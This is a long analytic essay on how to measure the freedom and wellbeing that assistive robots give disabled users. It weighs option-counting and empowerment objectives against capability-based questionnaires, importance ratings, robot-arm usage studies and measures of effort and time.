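But Carter's theory was not designed for cases like Ruth's. He defends a version of negative freedom, the absence of obstacles created by other people. Somebody who locks a cupboard may reduce Ruth's freedom in this sense, but her weak hands do not. Sen objects that negative freedom leaves too much out, because people can die in a famine even though nobody has prevented them from buying food. A robot designer who borrows Carter's argument has to apply it to what a person can actually do, which is Sen's focus, and not just to what others stop her from doing.

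Carter also has to say what counts as one action, or in his terms, how to measure a quantity of action. Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden doubt that anyone can divide a person's possible actions without deciding which differences between them matter. The same doubt applies to counting the six white mugs in Ruth's cupboard.

### Options that a reasonable person might want

Some economists have looked for a rule between counting every option and counting only those the person prefers. Jones and Sugden suggested in 1982 that an option matters if a reasonable person in the same position might want it. Pattanaik and Xu turned this idea into two rules in 1998, both starting from a set of reasonable preferences.

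The first rule counts the options that would be best, or tied for best, on the menu under at least one reasonable preference. If Ruth can have coffee, tea or cold dishwater, her score is two. This rule excludes bad options when the menu has better ones, but it doesn't solve Sen's example, because hopping is the best item on a menu that contains nothing else. The second rule also removes any option that every reasonable person would find worse than something on the other menu. The hopping menu then scores zero and the walking menu scores one.

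Neither rule removes duplicates, because six identical mugs all tie for best and so all six count. Somebody also has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and Ruth's own may not be among them. Suppose she wants to keep a broken radio on the kitchen shelf because her father built it. A robot that counted only what most sensible people might want would have no reason to keep it within her reach. An option-count objective would at least give the radio the same weight as everything else.

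Jones and Sugden also found a contradiction in this approach. Walking is better than hopping on any reasonable view, so adding walking to a menu of only hopping should increase freedom, while adding hopping to a menu of only walking should change nothing. The menu with both would then offer more freedom than hopping alone and the same freedom as walking alone. This contradicts the assumption that all one-option menus offer equal freedom. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses a variation of this theorem to argue that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. Someone who already agrees with Sen can avoid the contradiction more easily by dropping the assumption about one-option menus.

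### Options that differ from one another

In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed measuring how varied a menu is by sorting its options into groups of similar things and counting the groups. The red and blue cars then count as one option, and the train and the red car as two. Van Hees objects that this rule ignores how much the options differ. A choice between a blue train and a red bus scores the same as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine.

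Other proposals treat options as points in space and measure how far they spread. One uses the greatest distance between any two options. Van Hees tests this measure on opinions that lie on a line from left to right. By this measure, people allowed to express only the two most extreme opinions would have as much freedom of speech as people who could also express anything in between. Du and colleagues' variance substitute has a similar fault, since it gives a higher score to the two ends of a shelf than to eleven positions along it.

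Van Hees then looked for a version of the independence axiom that takes differences between options into account. If two menus rank equally and the same option is added to both, the menu from which it differs more should rank higher. If one menu already ranks higher, it should continue to do so when the new option differs from it at least as much as from the other menu. A natural measure of how much an option differs from a menu is its distance from the nearest item on that menu.

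This rule contradicts itself when the options are holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks. The one-week holiday alone ranks equal to the four-week holiday alone. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4} once the three-week holiday is added to both menus. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest item on each of these menus, so adding it to both keeps the order, and {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. But adding the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second gives the opposite ranking. Van Hees shows that using the greatest distance instead of the smallest also leads to a contradiction.

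These results don't rule out every measure of diversity, and van Hees points to other theories that avoid them. But they show that "count the options, but adjust for similarity" is not yet a rule a programmer could write down. Shnayderman (2016), in *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, criticises Carter on this point. A menu's diversity seems to depend on whether its options differ significantly, and it is hard to tell which differences are significant without saying what matters to people.

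### The capability approach

Sen's alternative starts from a person's life instead of a menu of goods. In his terms, a person's functionings are the things she does and the states she is in, such as being well nourished, moving about freely or having friends round. Her capability is her real opportunity to achieve functionings that she has reason to value. Two people with the same goods may have very different capabilities. A robot arm can help Ruth host her friends in a kitchen with wide doorways, but the same arm is much less use to someone whose wheelchair won't fit through the kitchen door.

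Proponents of the capability approach agree with option-counters that an opportunity can matter even if a person doesn't use it, and that help should leave her to choose. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten more. Proponents also agree with rehabilitation researchers that some activities matter far more than others. Their standard, what a person has "reason to value", is meant to be more demanding than what she happens to want, partly because people who have long had little may stop wanting more.

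Weighing options requires someone to say which opportunities matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment, and holds that every society owes its members at least a threshold level of each. She argues that a list is needed because the general aim of promoting freedom gives no guidance, since some freedoms are trivial and others, such as the freedom to pollute, harm people. Without a list, a disabled woman who is shut out of public life could not point to a specific thing her society had failed to provide.

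Sen accepts lists of capabilities for particular purposes but refuses to endorse a single list for all of them. He thinks the people affected should decide what goes on a list through public discussion, and that a philosopher who fixes it in advance takes that decision away from them. Nussbaum replies that her list is general, leaves room for local detail and remains open to revision. They disagree partly about what the list is for. A list in a constitution has to be firm enough to hold governments to, whereas the designers of one kitchen robot can ask its users what to include.

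Heitzig and Potham avoid this approach partly because someone would have to compile such a list, and partly because a robot would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. A robot can work out from a model of the kitchen whether Ruth can reach a cup, but "affiliation" doesn't correspond to any position of its gripper. Their own measure still depends on a list of possible goals, though, so they still face the problem of compiling a list.

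### Questionnaires about capability

Researchers who evaluate health and social care have turned the approach into short questionnaires. Al-Janabi, Flynn and Coast published one for adults, the ICECAP-A, in 2012. They took its five topics from interviews with members of the British public: feeling settled and secure, having love, friendship and support, being independent, achieving and progressing, and having enjoyment and pleasure. Each topic has four possible answers, worded in terms of what a person can have or is able to do. Ruth could therefore answer that she "can have" a lot of love, friendship and support even in a month when she chose to see nobody.

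The weights also come from the public. Researchers showed people in the UK descriptions of lives, with one answer for each topic, and asked which part of each life was best and which was worst. They used these choices to calculate a value for every answer, scaled so that a person with all the top answers scores 1 and a person with all the bottom answers scores 0. Ruth's score would rise by about 0.09 if the coffee robot moved her from "a little" love, friendship and support to "quite a lot", and by about 0.07 if the reach robot moved her from being independent in "a few things" to "many things". The two robots' benefits would therefore be much closer on the ICECAP-A than in Ruth's own judgment.

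The question about independence is labelled "autonomy", but someone who directs an aide well may hesitate to say that she is "able to be completely independent". The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), which researchers at the University of Kent helped develop, suits her better. It covers eight areas: control over daily life, personal cleanliness, food and drink, safety, social participation, how people spend their time, the state of their home, and dignity. The best answer to its first question is "I have as much control over my daily life as I want". Ruth can choose that answer even if someone else does up her buttons. The dignity question is about how the way people help her makes her feel about herself.

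ASCOT's lower answers describe needs that a person's care leaves unmet more than opportunities, so the toolkit measures a mixture of what people can do and how they are living. Its weights come from similar best-and-worst choices by members of the public in England, combined with questions about how many years of life people would give up to avoid a poor situation. Control over daily life carries the most weight. In one version, an interviewer also asks what the person's life would be like without the service. The difference between the scores with and without the service estimates how much it helps, though this relies on the person's ability to imagine doing without it.

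With fixed questions and public weights, the official can compare Ruth's arm with the neighbour's stairlift, which her COPM ratings did not allow. But the weights don't reflect Ruth's own priorities. Even if her Thursdays matter to her more than anything else in the week, they count in the score only for what the average respondent thought friendship was worth.

### Assistance by AI in capability terms

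London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the approach to say when an AI system really assists someone. They adapt a formula of Sen's for how a person turns what she has into what she does:

$$b = f(x;\, s, c)$$

Here $x$ is her resources, including any AI system and the information on how to use it. Her own characteristics, such as the strength of her hands, are $c$, and the society around her, including its buildings and customs, is $s$. The function $f$ is the way she chooses to use her resources. The result, $b$, is a bundle of functionings rather than a single action, so "makes coffee and has the afternoon left for her friends" is a different bundle from "makes coffee and goes back to bed". Her freedom, $Q$, is the set of all bundles open to her.

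On London and Heidari's account, a larger $Q$ counts for little by itself. They call a benefit weak if it lets someone do something new without improving her basic capabilities or advancing her life plans. One of their examples is a smart speaker that plays music without a phone or computer, which for many people is only a small convenience. Being able to reach most of the reach robot's sixty objects would also be a weak benefit. Help is meaningful if it improves her access to basic capabilities, for which they use Nussbaum's ten, or if it opens up a life that is better by her own considered values. The reach robot could meet the first condition if it let Ruth pick up her phone after a fall, and the coffee robot meets the second.

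They also set two conditions that any interaction must meet to be morally permissible. First, it must leave the person at least one bundle in which she is above the threshold on every basic capability, if she had one before. Second, it must not take away the lives she has most reason to choose:

$$\forall\, b \in M(Q, v)\ \ \exists\, b' \in Q' :\ v(b') \succeq v(b)$$

$Q'$ is her freedom afterwards, and $v$ rates each bundle separately against each of her goals in life. A bundle is in $M(Q,v)$ if no other available bundle does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. For each bundle in $M(Q,v)$, she must still have one at least as good afterwards.

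Neither condition protects the number of options. A robot may put forty unused objects out of Ruth's reach if nothing in her plans depends on them. But the second condition would forbid a robot from giving her sixty new objects if doing so made her Thursdays impossible, with nothing as good in their place. An objective that counts options could favor the second robot over the first.

London and Heidari let the thresholds vary with a person's characteristics, because a profound disability may put the usual level of some capability out of reach. But what is out of reach depends on the equipment available. Before there were robot arms, someone might have set Ruth's threshold for control over her environment very low and concluded that nobody owed her anything more.

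The model also allows an assistant to overrule someone, though rarely. In an example that London and Heidari adapt, a woman absent-mindedly boards a subway train going the wrong way, and her friend drags her off. London and Heidari consider this justified if the friend knows what she would choose on reflection, she is missing some fact, there is no way to tell her in time, and the intervention harms her no more than the mistake would. Stopping Ruth's arm when it is about to pour boiling water beside the cup could meet all four conditions. Refusing her a third coffee would not meet the third, since a robot that can speak can tell her the time first.

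All of this requires knowing what Ruth values, and option-count objectives were meant to work without that knowledge. London and Heidari want their model to give engineers and ethicists a common language while a system is being designed. They do not offer it as a robot's objective. They say they do not currently intend anyone to automate it, and they expect serious ethical and technical problems if someone tried. They also avoid reducing a life to one score. If one bundle is better for Ruth's friendships and another for her garden, neither ranks above the other, and the choice is hers. Software that plans by maximising a single number would need a fixed rate for trading one against the other.

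## Valued activities and merely possible ones

Suppose Ruth can have one of two new robots. The broad robot would let her do 16 new things, such as sharpening pencils and changing the batteries in an old torch, and she rates the importance of each at 1 out of 10. The narrow robot would let her do only four new things, such as picking up her phone when it falls, but she rates each of them 9.

| | Broad robot | Narrow robot |
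|---|---|---|
| New activities | 16 | 4 |
| Logarithm of the count | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Sum of importance ratings | 16 | 36 |

The broad robot has the higher count and the narrow robot has the higher sum. The logarithm would also be Ruth's goal-attainment power if she were sure to succeed at whichever activity she picked and these were the only goals on the list.

Adding up the ratings treats a 9 as worth exactly nine 1s, which Ruth never said, and it would let 37 trivial activities outscore the narrow robot. If 1 means "not important at all", a designer could subtract one from every rating, and then no number of pencils would outweigh the phone. In this example, though, the narrow robot comes out ahead under any scoring that makes a 9 worth more than four 1s.

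An assistant that treats all reachable outcomes alike would still give Ruth the broad robot. Its designers would need a good reason to ignore her ratings.

### A theorem that links influence to reward

The best formal reason is Theorem 3.1 in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which connects effective empowerment to how well people get what they want:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

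Here $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, and $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward a person obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over everything she might want. $\beta$ measures how strongly she favors actions that serve her wishes, and $e$ is about 2.72. The inequality holds if the robot looks far enough ahead. Rearranged, it means the average reward is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, so a robot that increases effective empowerment also increases this guaranteed minimum.

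The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first, "skill coverage", treats a person's wishes as a fixed budget of reward divided among all the states of the world, and assumes that every way of dividing it is equally likely. The second, "ergodicity", assumes that the person and the robot could behave in some way that gives every state a chance of coming up later, wherever they start.

The first step of the proof assumes that nothing is irreversible and that the robot looks very far ahead. Under those assumptions, a single action has no lasting effect on where things end up, but what the person wants does, because it guides all her later actions. Her present actions therefore give an observer no more information about the distant future than about what she wants. The second step limits how much information they give about what she wants. Someone who has little to gain from one action over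 another picks almost at random, so her choice reveals little. If her actions reveal a lot, she must have had something to gain.

This does connect influence to reward, but only to reward averaged over all conceivable wishes, not to reward under Ruth's own. Under skill coverage, strong preferences are extremely rare. With 20 states, the chance that a person cares more about one of them than about the other 19 together is about 1 in 26,000, and it shrinks as states are added. Someone who cares a great deal about four activities and hardly at all about sixteen others has almost no effect on the average.

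According to the paper, the argument also works for other distributions of wishes, but the objective then needs "a correction term" that favours the states people are more likely to want. Designers who drop the even distribution therefore need some information about what people want, which they had hoped to do without.

An average may be the right target for a manufacturer that ships the same arm to thousands of homes. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* defends empowerment this way, arguing that it leads an assistant to take broadly useful actions that are "helpful for the most people". But once the arm is on Ruth's wheelchair, it has one user, and she can tell it things about herself that the manufacturer couldn't have known.

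Raising the guaranteed minimum also need not raise the reward a person actually gets. A robot could double the guarantee from 0.1 to 0.2 while the average reward fell from 0.7 to 0.5, and the theorem would still hold. The guarantee is weakest for people who choose well. With an effective empowerment of 1, it falls from 0.27 when $\beta$ is 10 to 0.027 when $\beta$ is 100. The simulated kitchens are better evidence for the method than the theorem is, because the method did raise the cook's scores there.

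### Having a child

Both assumptions of the theorem fail for the couple who give up most of their holiday choices by having a child, because they want a child much more than most other things and can't undo having one. The paper describes this kind of conflict, in which pursuing one goal limits a person's capacity to pursue others, as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment.

Having a child is itself an option, so a defender of option-count objectives can rightly say that an assistant that got in the way would reduce the count. But the reduction is tiny. Suppose the couple have 64 holidays to choose from each year, and would have eight with a small child. Stopping them from having the child removes one option out of 65, which lowers the score by about 0.02 bits. Letting them go ahead lowers it by three bits every year until the child is older. An assistant that added up these scores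 over time would have a reason to stop them if it expected them to choose the child.

The defender can add that a child brings new things to do, such as going to school plays, and that a good list would include them. The couple might then have more options with a child than without one. But that would be luck, since their decision doesn't depend on whether the school plays outnumber the lost holidays.

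Ruth's Thursdays are a milder case. Her friends come because they can rely on her to be home with coffee ready, and she can offer them that only by giving up whatever else she might do on Thursday afternoons. Many of the things people value most require them to keep a commitment like this for years.

### Should every goal carry the same weight?

Heitzig and Potham make equal treatment an axiom called neutrality. Their robot could therefore replace Ruth's four important activities with four trivial ones without changing her score. By the same reasoning, Sen's office worker would lose nothing by having to hop home instead of walking.

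As they did in 2025, Heitzig and Potham defend this by arguing that it is hard to infer people's goals or understand what they mean, and that acting on a mistaken profile is risky. Their working hypothesis is that a robot can ignore a person's actual goals and still be useful, but they have not yet tested this with real people.

These are good reasons not to guess Ruth's goals from how she moves the joystick, but much weaker reasons to ignore a rating she has given. The robot needs only a number for each item, such as Ruth's 9 for the phone. It doesn't have to infer anything from her behaviour or understand what a phone means to her. Her ratings will go out of date, but a therapist can ask her again.

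Carter's worry about who decides which freedoms matter is a more persuasive defence of neutrality. A care company might give television a high weight because residents who are watching it don't ring for staff. If the robot had to treat all goals alike, the company couldn't openly favour television, but it could achieve the same effect by listing forty channels as separate goals, like the six mugs in Ruth's cupboard. Somebody has to decide what counts as a separate goal because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies.

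Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, revise those weights as it learns, and gradually discount old information at a rate the designers set. This breaks neutrality, and how much it helps Ruth depends on how far the robot moves away from equal weights. One could weight the 20 activities that the broad and narrow robots offer between them by mixing equal weights with weights proportional to her ratings. The narrow robot then comes out ahead only when her ratings make up more than about 61% of the mix, so a cautious designer who used half of each would still give her the pencils.

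### Letting behaviour do the weighting

Effective empowerment seems to avoid the whole problem because it measures only the influence that a person uses. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* therefore describes it as helping people reach "the desired states, not all states". Suppose Ruth would use only two of the broad robot's 16 activities but all four of the narrow robot's, and would choose equally often among the ones she uses. Her choices would have one bit of immediate influence with the broad robot and two bits with the narrow one, so the better robot would score higher without anyone asking her for a rating.

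But a person can influence a result without getting what she wants, as when the software update swapped Ruth's buttons. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface for someone with two possible goals. It gives her the right result nine times in ten, and otherwise fails in the same way whichever goal she has. If she pursues her goal by a fixed rule, her actions have 0.9 bits of influence. They still have 0.9 bits if a fault swaps the two results, even though she then never gets what she wants.

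Researchers also disagree about whether the measure counts options a person never uses. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* compares two people in locked rooms and assigns higher effective empowerment to the one with a key, even if that person doesn't choose to leave. Under the formula above, however, a key adds influence only if its owner sometimes uses it. Someone who unlocks the door one day in a hundred gets about 0.08 bits from it, and someone who never does gets none. A measure based on what people actually do therefore can't also count keys they never use.

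An option that someone never uses can still matter, because people get used to restrictions. Philosophers and economists use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that people have shaped to fit what they can get. Someone who spent ten years in a care home where residents weren't allowed in the kitchen might move into her own flat and still never cook. An assistant that learned from her behaviour would have no reason to make the stove easier to reach.

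*Experiences of Patients Living in a Unique Leprosy Hospice in Greece* describes a real case of this difficulty. When doctors stopped isolating people with leprosy, the patients received pensions and could leave. But they had become deeply attached to the institution and struggled to run a household, and some of those who left came back. One patient, who returned in 1982 after a house fire, worried that a new landlord might not allow religious icons and dolls, and valued not having to think about rent, water or electricity.

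An assistant that learned from these patients' behaviour might conclude that they had little use for the gate. It could not tell how far their staying reflected years of confinement and how far it was a sensible response to insecure housing outside, and both may be true of the same person. A plain count of reachable options does better here because it gives the assistant a reason to keep the gate open however rarely anyone uses it. This is the strongest argument for treating outcomes alike, and it applies to the people who have most often had others decide for them.

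### When people rate their own lives

The same argument counts against self-rated importance. If Ruth had given up on having friends round, she might rate making coffee at 2 or not name it at all. A robot that used her ratings would then help her settle for less.

*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports a survey of 65 people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Seventy-two percent said they were happy, and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. Yet only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their participation in social life. Another study surveyed 39 people in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, and their quality of life in 2013 was unrelated to the severity of their disability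 in 2007.

It would be arrogant to dismiss these people's reports of happiness. Finding new sources of satisfaction after a catastrophic illness is an achievement. But the survey also shows that a happy person may still lack things that matter to them. A designer who asked only about happiness would miss much of the need for help that questions about how people spent their days would reveal.

According to *Quality of life in a broader perspective*, the fixed areas and public weights of the social care questionnaire ASCOT help guard against adaptation, since a malnourished person who has stopped complaining still gets a low score. The words "as I want" in its top answers also prompt people to consider whether things could be better. On this approach, adapted preferences aren't wrong in themselves, since helping people to cope is part of what social care is for, but they don't show that nothing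 could improve.

Therapists also let people try things. Ruth has never painted with a robot arm, so any rating she gave it now would be a guess. After two afternoons with a brush in the gripper, she would know whether she enjoyed it and whether it was worth the trouble. She could then change her goals at the next interview. *Perspectives of Multidisciplinary Professional Teams during Assessment Processes for ATD Selection*, which concerns public provision in Japan, recommends choosing a device only after carefully assessing the person's activities, surroundings and preferences, and often adjusting the device before use.

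Somebody still has to suggest activities for Ruth to try. If a therapist offered only those she had already named, she would never rediscover the ones she had given up on. A long list of possible activities, including many that she now rates 1, would be useful here. Treating activities equally makes more sense for choosing what to let her try than for deciding what the robot should help with every day.

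Trials have limits, though. Two afternoons in the kitchen won't undo ten years of being kept out of it, and some choices, such as having a child, can't be tried temporarily.

### What people do with a robot arm

In *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, Spittel, Meyer and colleagues (2024) compared how people hoped to use an arm like Ruth's with how people used it in practice. Their participants had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which people gradually lose the use of their muscles. At nine clinics in Germany, 85 patients for whom an arm had been recommended said which functions they could imagine using. Later, 14 people who had used the arm for at least three months said which functions they used.

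| Function | Expected to use it (85 patients) | Used it (14 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 89% | 79% |
| Serving drinks | 86% | 79% |
| Movements close to the body | 88% | 71% |
| Pressing buttons | 87% | 71% |
| Opening doors and cabinets | 85% | 64% |

Ten of the 14 users (71%) used the arm every day, and the other four used it several times a week. All 14 found it useful and felt safe with it. Nine used it to serve food, and some prepared drinks with it, but nobody used it to prepare meals.

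The lower figures for actual use don't show that people were disappointed, because the two columns describe different groups and, with 14 users, each person accounts for seven percentage points. Only 32 of the 85 patients received an arm during the study, and 18 of those 32 did not take part in the second survey. Spittel and colleagues warn that in such a serious disease, some people die or become too ill to return to the clinic. The users had also been carefully selected, because the supplier tried out the arm with each patient before the health insurer decided whether to pay. People who receive a device without a trial may use it less.

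The survey's figures don't show why meal preparation is absent. The arm may not have been able to manage it, it may have taken too long, or someone else in the house may have liked to cook. A better gripper wouldn't help somebody who is happy for her husband to do the cooking.

The patients' own suggestions are more revealing. They included stroking a pet, watering flowers and turning pages. Spittel and colleagues take the strong interest in "movements close to the body", such as scratching an itch or putting on glasses, as a sign that people want privacy and a say over their own bodies. A count of outcomes gives scratching your own nose no more weight than reaching a box of light bulbs. But being able to scratch may be the main reason to have the arm for someone who would otherwise have to call a carer for every itch.

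In *The use of robotic arms for individuals with severe upper-limb disabilities*, a letter responding to the study, Fortin-Bédard, Atigossou and colleagues (2025) complain that the study overlooked earlier research on people with other conditions. Some of that research supports each side of the argument about counting. In two earlier studies, people used their robotic arms mostly for eating and drinking, which suggests that a few activities account for most of an arm's use. Other studies found that users took part in a greater variety of everyday activities and social roles. Variety therefore seems to matter to users, but these studies counted whole areas of life, such as personal care, rather than objects within reach. Gaining one new area could mean more to Ruth than being able to reach thirty more objects in an area she already has.

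The letter also cites a study in which a robot arm reduced the help people needed by an average of 1.2 hours a day, and an economic model that estimated caregiving time could fall by 41%. A few frequent activities could account for reductions like these if each would otherwise require a carer.

### Devices that people stop using

Assistive devices that people abandon once offered them new options. Phillips and Zhao (1993) surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities and found that they had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. Abandonment was more likely when nobody had considered the user's opinion in choosing the device, when the device was easy to obtain or performed badly, and when the user's needs or priorities had changed. The link with easy procurement is a problem for the view that more options are always better. When a device is easy to obtain, it may be that nobody checks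 whether it suits the person's life.

Later estimates vary widely. *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements* gives a commonly reported rate of up to 30% one year after delivery, while *Identification of clinically related requirements of a novel assistive device* cites rates of up to 60%. *From abandonment to adoption* reports 17% at three months for some low-vision aids and up to 78% for hearing aids, and calls the foundational research limited and outdated. These figures cover different devices over different periods, so they don't reliably predict the rate for robot arms.

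Abandonment is not always a failure, either. *From abandonment to adoption* includes cases in which people replace a device with a different type, and someone who swaps a magnifier for a phone app may be better off. An unused device can also be worth keeping, such as a manual wheelchair for when the powered one breaks down. But if a third of Ruth's equipment went unused because it had never suited her, a count of the options she could reach with it would be as high as if she used it every day.

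Some people reject a device that works well. *Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment*, a study of home controls operated by eye movements, cites research in which patients' non-acceptance accounted for 30.3% of the reasons for not using a device. For some of these patients, using the device seemed to confirm that they were disabled and had lost their independence. *Minor Resistance* describes a widely used model that attributes abandonment to a mismatch between the device and the person's needs, values and social setting. If Ruth's friends stared at the arm every time she poured, she might prefer to let one of them pour, and no measure of what the arm can reach would include that preference.

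Changing priorities are also a problem for importance ratings. Phillips and Zhao found that abandonment was highest in the first year and after five years. A robot that learned Ruth's ratings in its first month and never asked again would eventually help with activities she no longer cared about.

Even people who badly need a device's capabilities may choose something simpler. According to *Telling tales*, people with complex communication needs tend to rely on yes-or-no signals and paper boards, even though high-tech communication aids could let them say far more. This is partly because the aids are hard to use and take a lot of learning. A paper board offers fewer sentences, but a tired person can ask for tea just by pointing to the word.

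## Effort, time and fatigue

Writers on independent living often compare a person who gets dressed in 15 minutes with an aide's help and goes out for the day with one who takes two hours to dress alone and stays at home. It is unclear who first made this comparison, but DeJong and Shreve (2017), in *IL and Traditional Pardigms*, set out the idea behind it in a table that DeJong first drew up in 1978. The table lists "maximum self-care" as a goal of traditional rehabilitation, and control over "acceptable options" for everyday life in the community as the goal of independent living.

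The word "acceptable" matters because nothing stopped the person who stays at home from going out, but by the time she was dressed she had used up the morning and most of her strength.

The FIM would give her the higher score, because it rates dressing slowly without a helper above dressing quickly with one. The simplest option-count objective would rank the two people equally, because both can reach the shops.

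### Counting days instead of activities

Suppose Ruth has six and a quarter usable hours in a day and five things she might do, each taking two hours: see a friend, go to the library, answer her emails, paint, or work on her garden with the neighbour's son. Getting dressed takes her two hours alone, or 15 minutes with her aide.

| | Dressing alone | Dressing with help |
|---|---|---|
| Time left after dressing | 4 hours 15 minutes | 6 hours |
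| Activities she could do, taken one at a time | 5 | 5 |
| Most activities in one day | 2 | 3 |
| Possible day plans | 16 | 26 |

A day plan here is any set of activities that fits into the time left, including none at all. Dressing alone, Ruth has one empty plan, five plans with a single activity and ten with two, which makes 16. With help she also has the ten plans with three activities. In general, if she has time for at most $m$ of the five, the number of plans is

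$$N(m) = \sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{5}{k}$$

where the bracket stands for the number of ways to choose $k$ activities out of five. On a logarithmic scale, the aide's help is worth 0.7 bits. A count of activities would put its value at zero.

So an option count can reflect effort, as long as it counts whole plans that fit within a budget rather than single outcomes. This answers the complaint that option-counters ignore how much effort things take. The robot still needs no information about which of the five activities Ruth prefers.

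But the size of the benefit depends on what counts as a different plan. If painting before going to the library counts as a different plan from painting afterwards, the totals are 26 and 86, and the help is worth 1.7 bits.

### What the usual formulas do with time

The horizons and discount factors in AI researchers' formulas take some account of time. With a three-hour horizon, Ruth could reach none of the five activities if she dressed alone, but all five if she had help. With a horizon of four hours or more, the difference disappears. Discounting has a more gradual effect, and in goal-attainment power it lowers the value of every activity that has to wait for Ruth to finish dressing.

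Both count the two hours only as a delay. They would give the same score if Ruth slept through those hours while waiting for a late aide, even though she would then start the day rested.

A plain count of reachable states could also give 16 and 26 if the robot looked ahead to the end of the day and its description of the world recorded everything Ruth had done since morning. Some activities leave visible evidence, such as a finished painting that is still on the table at six o'clock. A friend's visit may leave none, so a robot that described only the positions of objects would count the painting and miss the visit. To count both, the designers would have to add a record of her activities to the robot's description of the world.

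Even then, time is only one limit on what a person can do. In *Functional performance and symptomatology of adults with skeletal dysplasia*, a study of people whose bones develop differently, most participants needed extra time to look after themselves. Four of them, a tenth of the group, had a helper for dressing because they had trouble reaching or because of pain and fatigue. The time a task takes doesn't measure how much pain or fatigue it causes. Someone may be able to do up every button in ten minutes but then be in more pain until the evening.

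Energy could have its own budget, and a designer could count the plans that fit within both budgets. Pain is harder to treat this way, because it doesn't always stop a person from doing things. Ruth might get through three activities with aching shoulders and wish she had done only one. Steering the arm might also take all her attention, so that she can't talk to her friends while she pours the coffee. A list of what she did that afternoon would still include both pouring coffee and seeing friends.

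### Whether people use the time that help saves

The dressing comparison assumes that the person with the aide then goes out, but she may not. *Consumer Management of Attendant Services*, Ulicny and Jones's review of research from the 1980s, describes a Pennsylvania programme that paid for attendants. Two years in, evaluators sent questionnaires to 720 users, and 380 replied. People who got more hours of help rated their quality of life higher. The number living alone had risen from 60 to 90, and significantly more were looking for work, but their activity and employment had changed little.

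That is a problem for anyone who sells help on the basis of the hours it frees. However, the evaluation didn't control for other obstacles, and Ulicny and Jones mention transport as one of them. An aide who has Ruth dressed by nine doesn't make the bus accessible, so she still can't get to the library. The plans in the calculation above that include the library were therefore never open to her, and the true rise was smaller than from 16 to 26.

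Help may also be limited to the home. In *Independent Living and Attendant care in Sweden*, Ratzka (1986), an economist who had used personal assistants since 1961, objects to terms such as "home care" because they suggest that disabled people spend the day inactive at home. Ratzka argues that help outside the home is just as necessary for taking part in the community.

Some people who have a great deal of help do lead the sort of life the comparison describes. *Independent living with Duchenne muscular dystrophy and home mechanical ventilation* reports interviews with 21 men in Japan who had left a sanatorium to live in the community. They had an average of 12.8 hours of help a day. Twelve worked at independent living centres, four were activists, and all 21 said they were content with their situation. But these men had all managed to leave and stay out, so we can't infer from their lives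 how everyone would live with the same hours of help.

Two hours is also an extremely long time to spend getting dressed. In *Middle-aged individuals with thalidomide embryopathy have undergone few surgical limb procedures*, 31 people born with limb differences reported how long they needed to get ready in the morning. Almost 70% needed half an hour or less, but 80% of those with severe leg malformations needed more. The time saved by an aide or a robot therefore differs greatly between people, and an average would hide those for whom that time determines whether they go out.

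### Measuring effort by watching and by asking

Including effort in a budget requires measuring it. Occupational therapists can assess it by observation, using the Assessment of Motor and Process Skills (AMPS). The person and the therapist choose two household tasks, such as making a sandwich or doing the laundry, and a trained rater watches the person do them. The rater scores 36 small skills on a four-point scale. Sixteen are motor skills, such as reaching, lifting and gripping, which reflect physical effort. The other 20 are process skills, such as choosing the right tools and doing things in a sensible order, which reflect organisation and efficiency.

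The ratings give overall motor and process scores, each measured in logits (logarithms of odds). A higher score means better performance, and a difference of at least half a logit counts as clinically meaningful.

The other approach is to ask people how demanding they found a task. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in straight after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers often average the six ratings, and a higher average means a heavier workload.

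An average like that can hide what wore the person out. If Ruth rated one kitchen task 80 for physical demand and 20 for mental demand, and another task the reverse, with the other four scales equal, both would get the same workload score. At the end of a day, when her arms were tired, she might manage the second task but not the first. Both instruments also cover only the task itself, so they can miss fatigue from a morning's work, which may not show until she cancels something at three o'clock.

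### A chair that saved effort and took longer

Observing people use a device and asking them about it can produce different results. *Exploring the Efficacy of Assistive Technology on the Quality of Occupational Performance* (Bjørnskov, Mortenson and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to test an activity chair, which has small wheels and an electric seat that rises and tilts. The chair lets people who tire easily or lose their balance cook and clean sitting down, with both hands free.

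Six Danish women with an average age of 57 took part, all first-time users of the chair. An occupational therapist visited each at home five times over about three months. At every visit the woman did two household tasks twice, once with the chair and once in her old way, in random order. The therapist timed her and scored her with the AMPS, and the woman rated her own effort, efficiency, safety, satisfaction and independence from 0 to 10.

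Four of the six women generally reported less effort with the chair. Five took longer with it, by about one to two and a half minutes per task, or between a quarter and almost half of their usual time. Three women therefore took longer but reported less effort. The one woman who reported less effort without taking longer was also the only one whose motor score was higher with the chair at every visit, by an average of 0.48 logits, just under the threshold. The other two took longer, noticed no clear reduction in effort, and were more satisfied without the chair.

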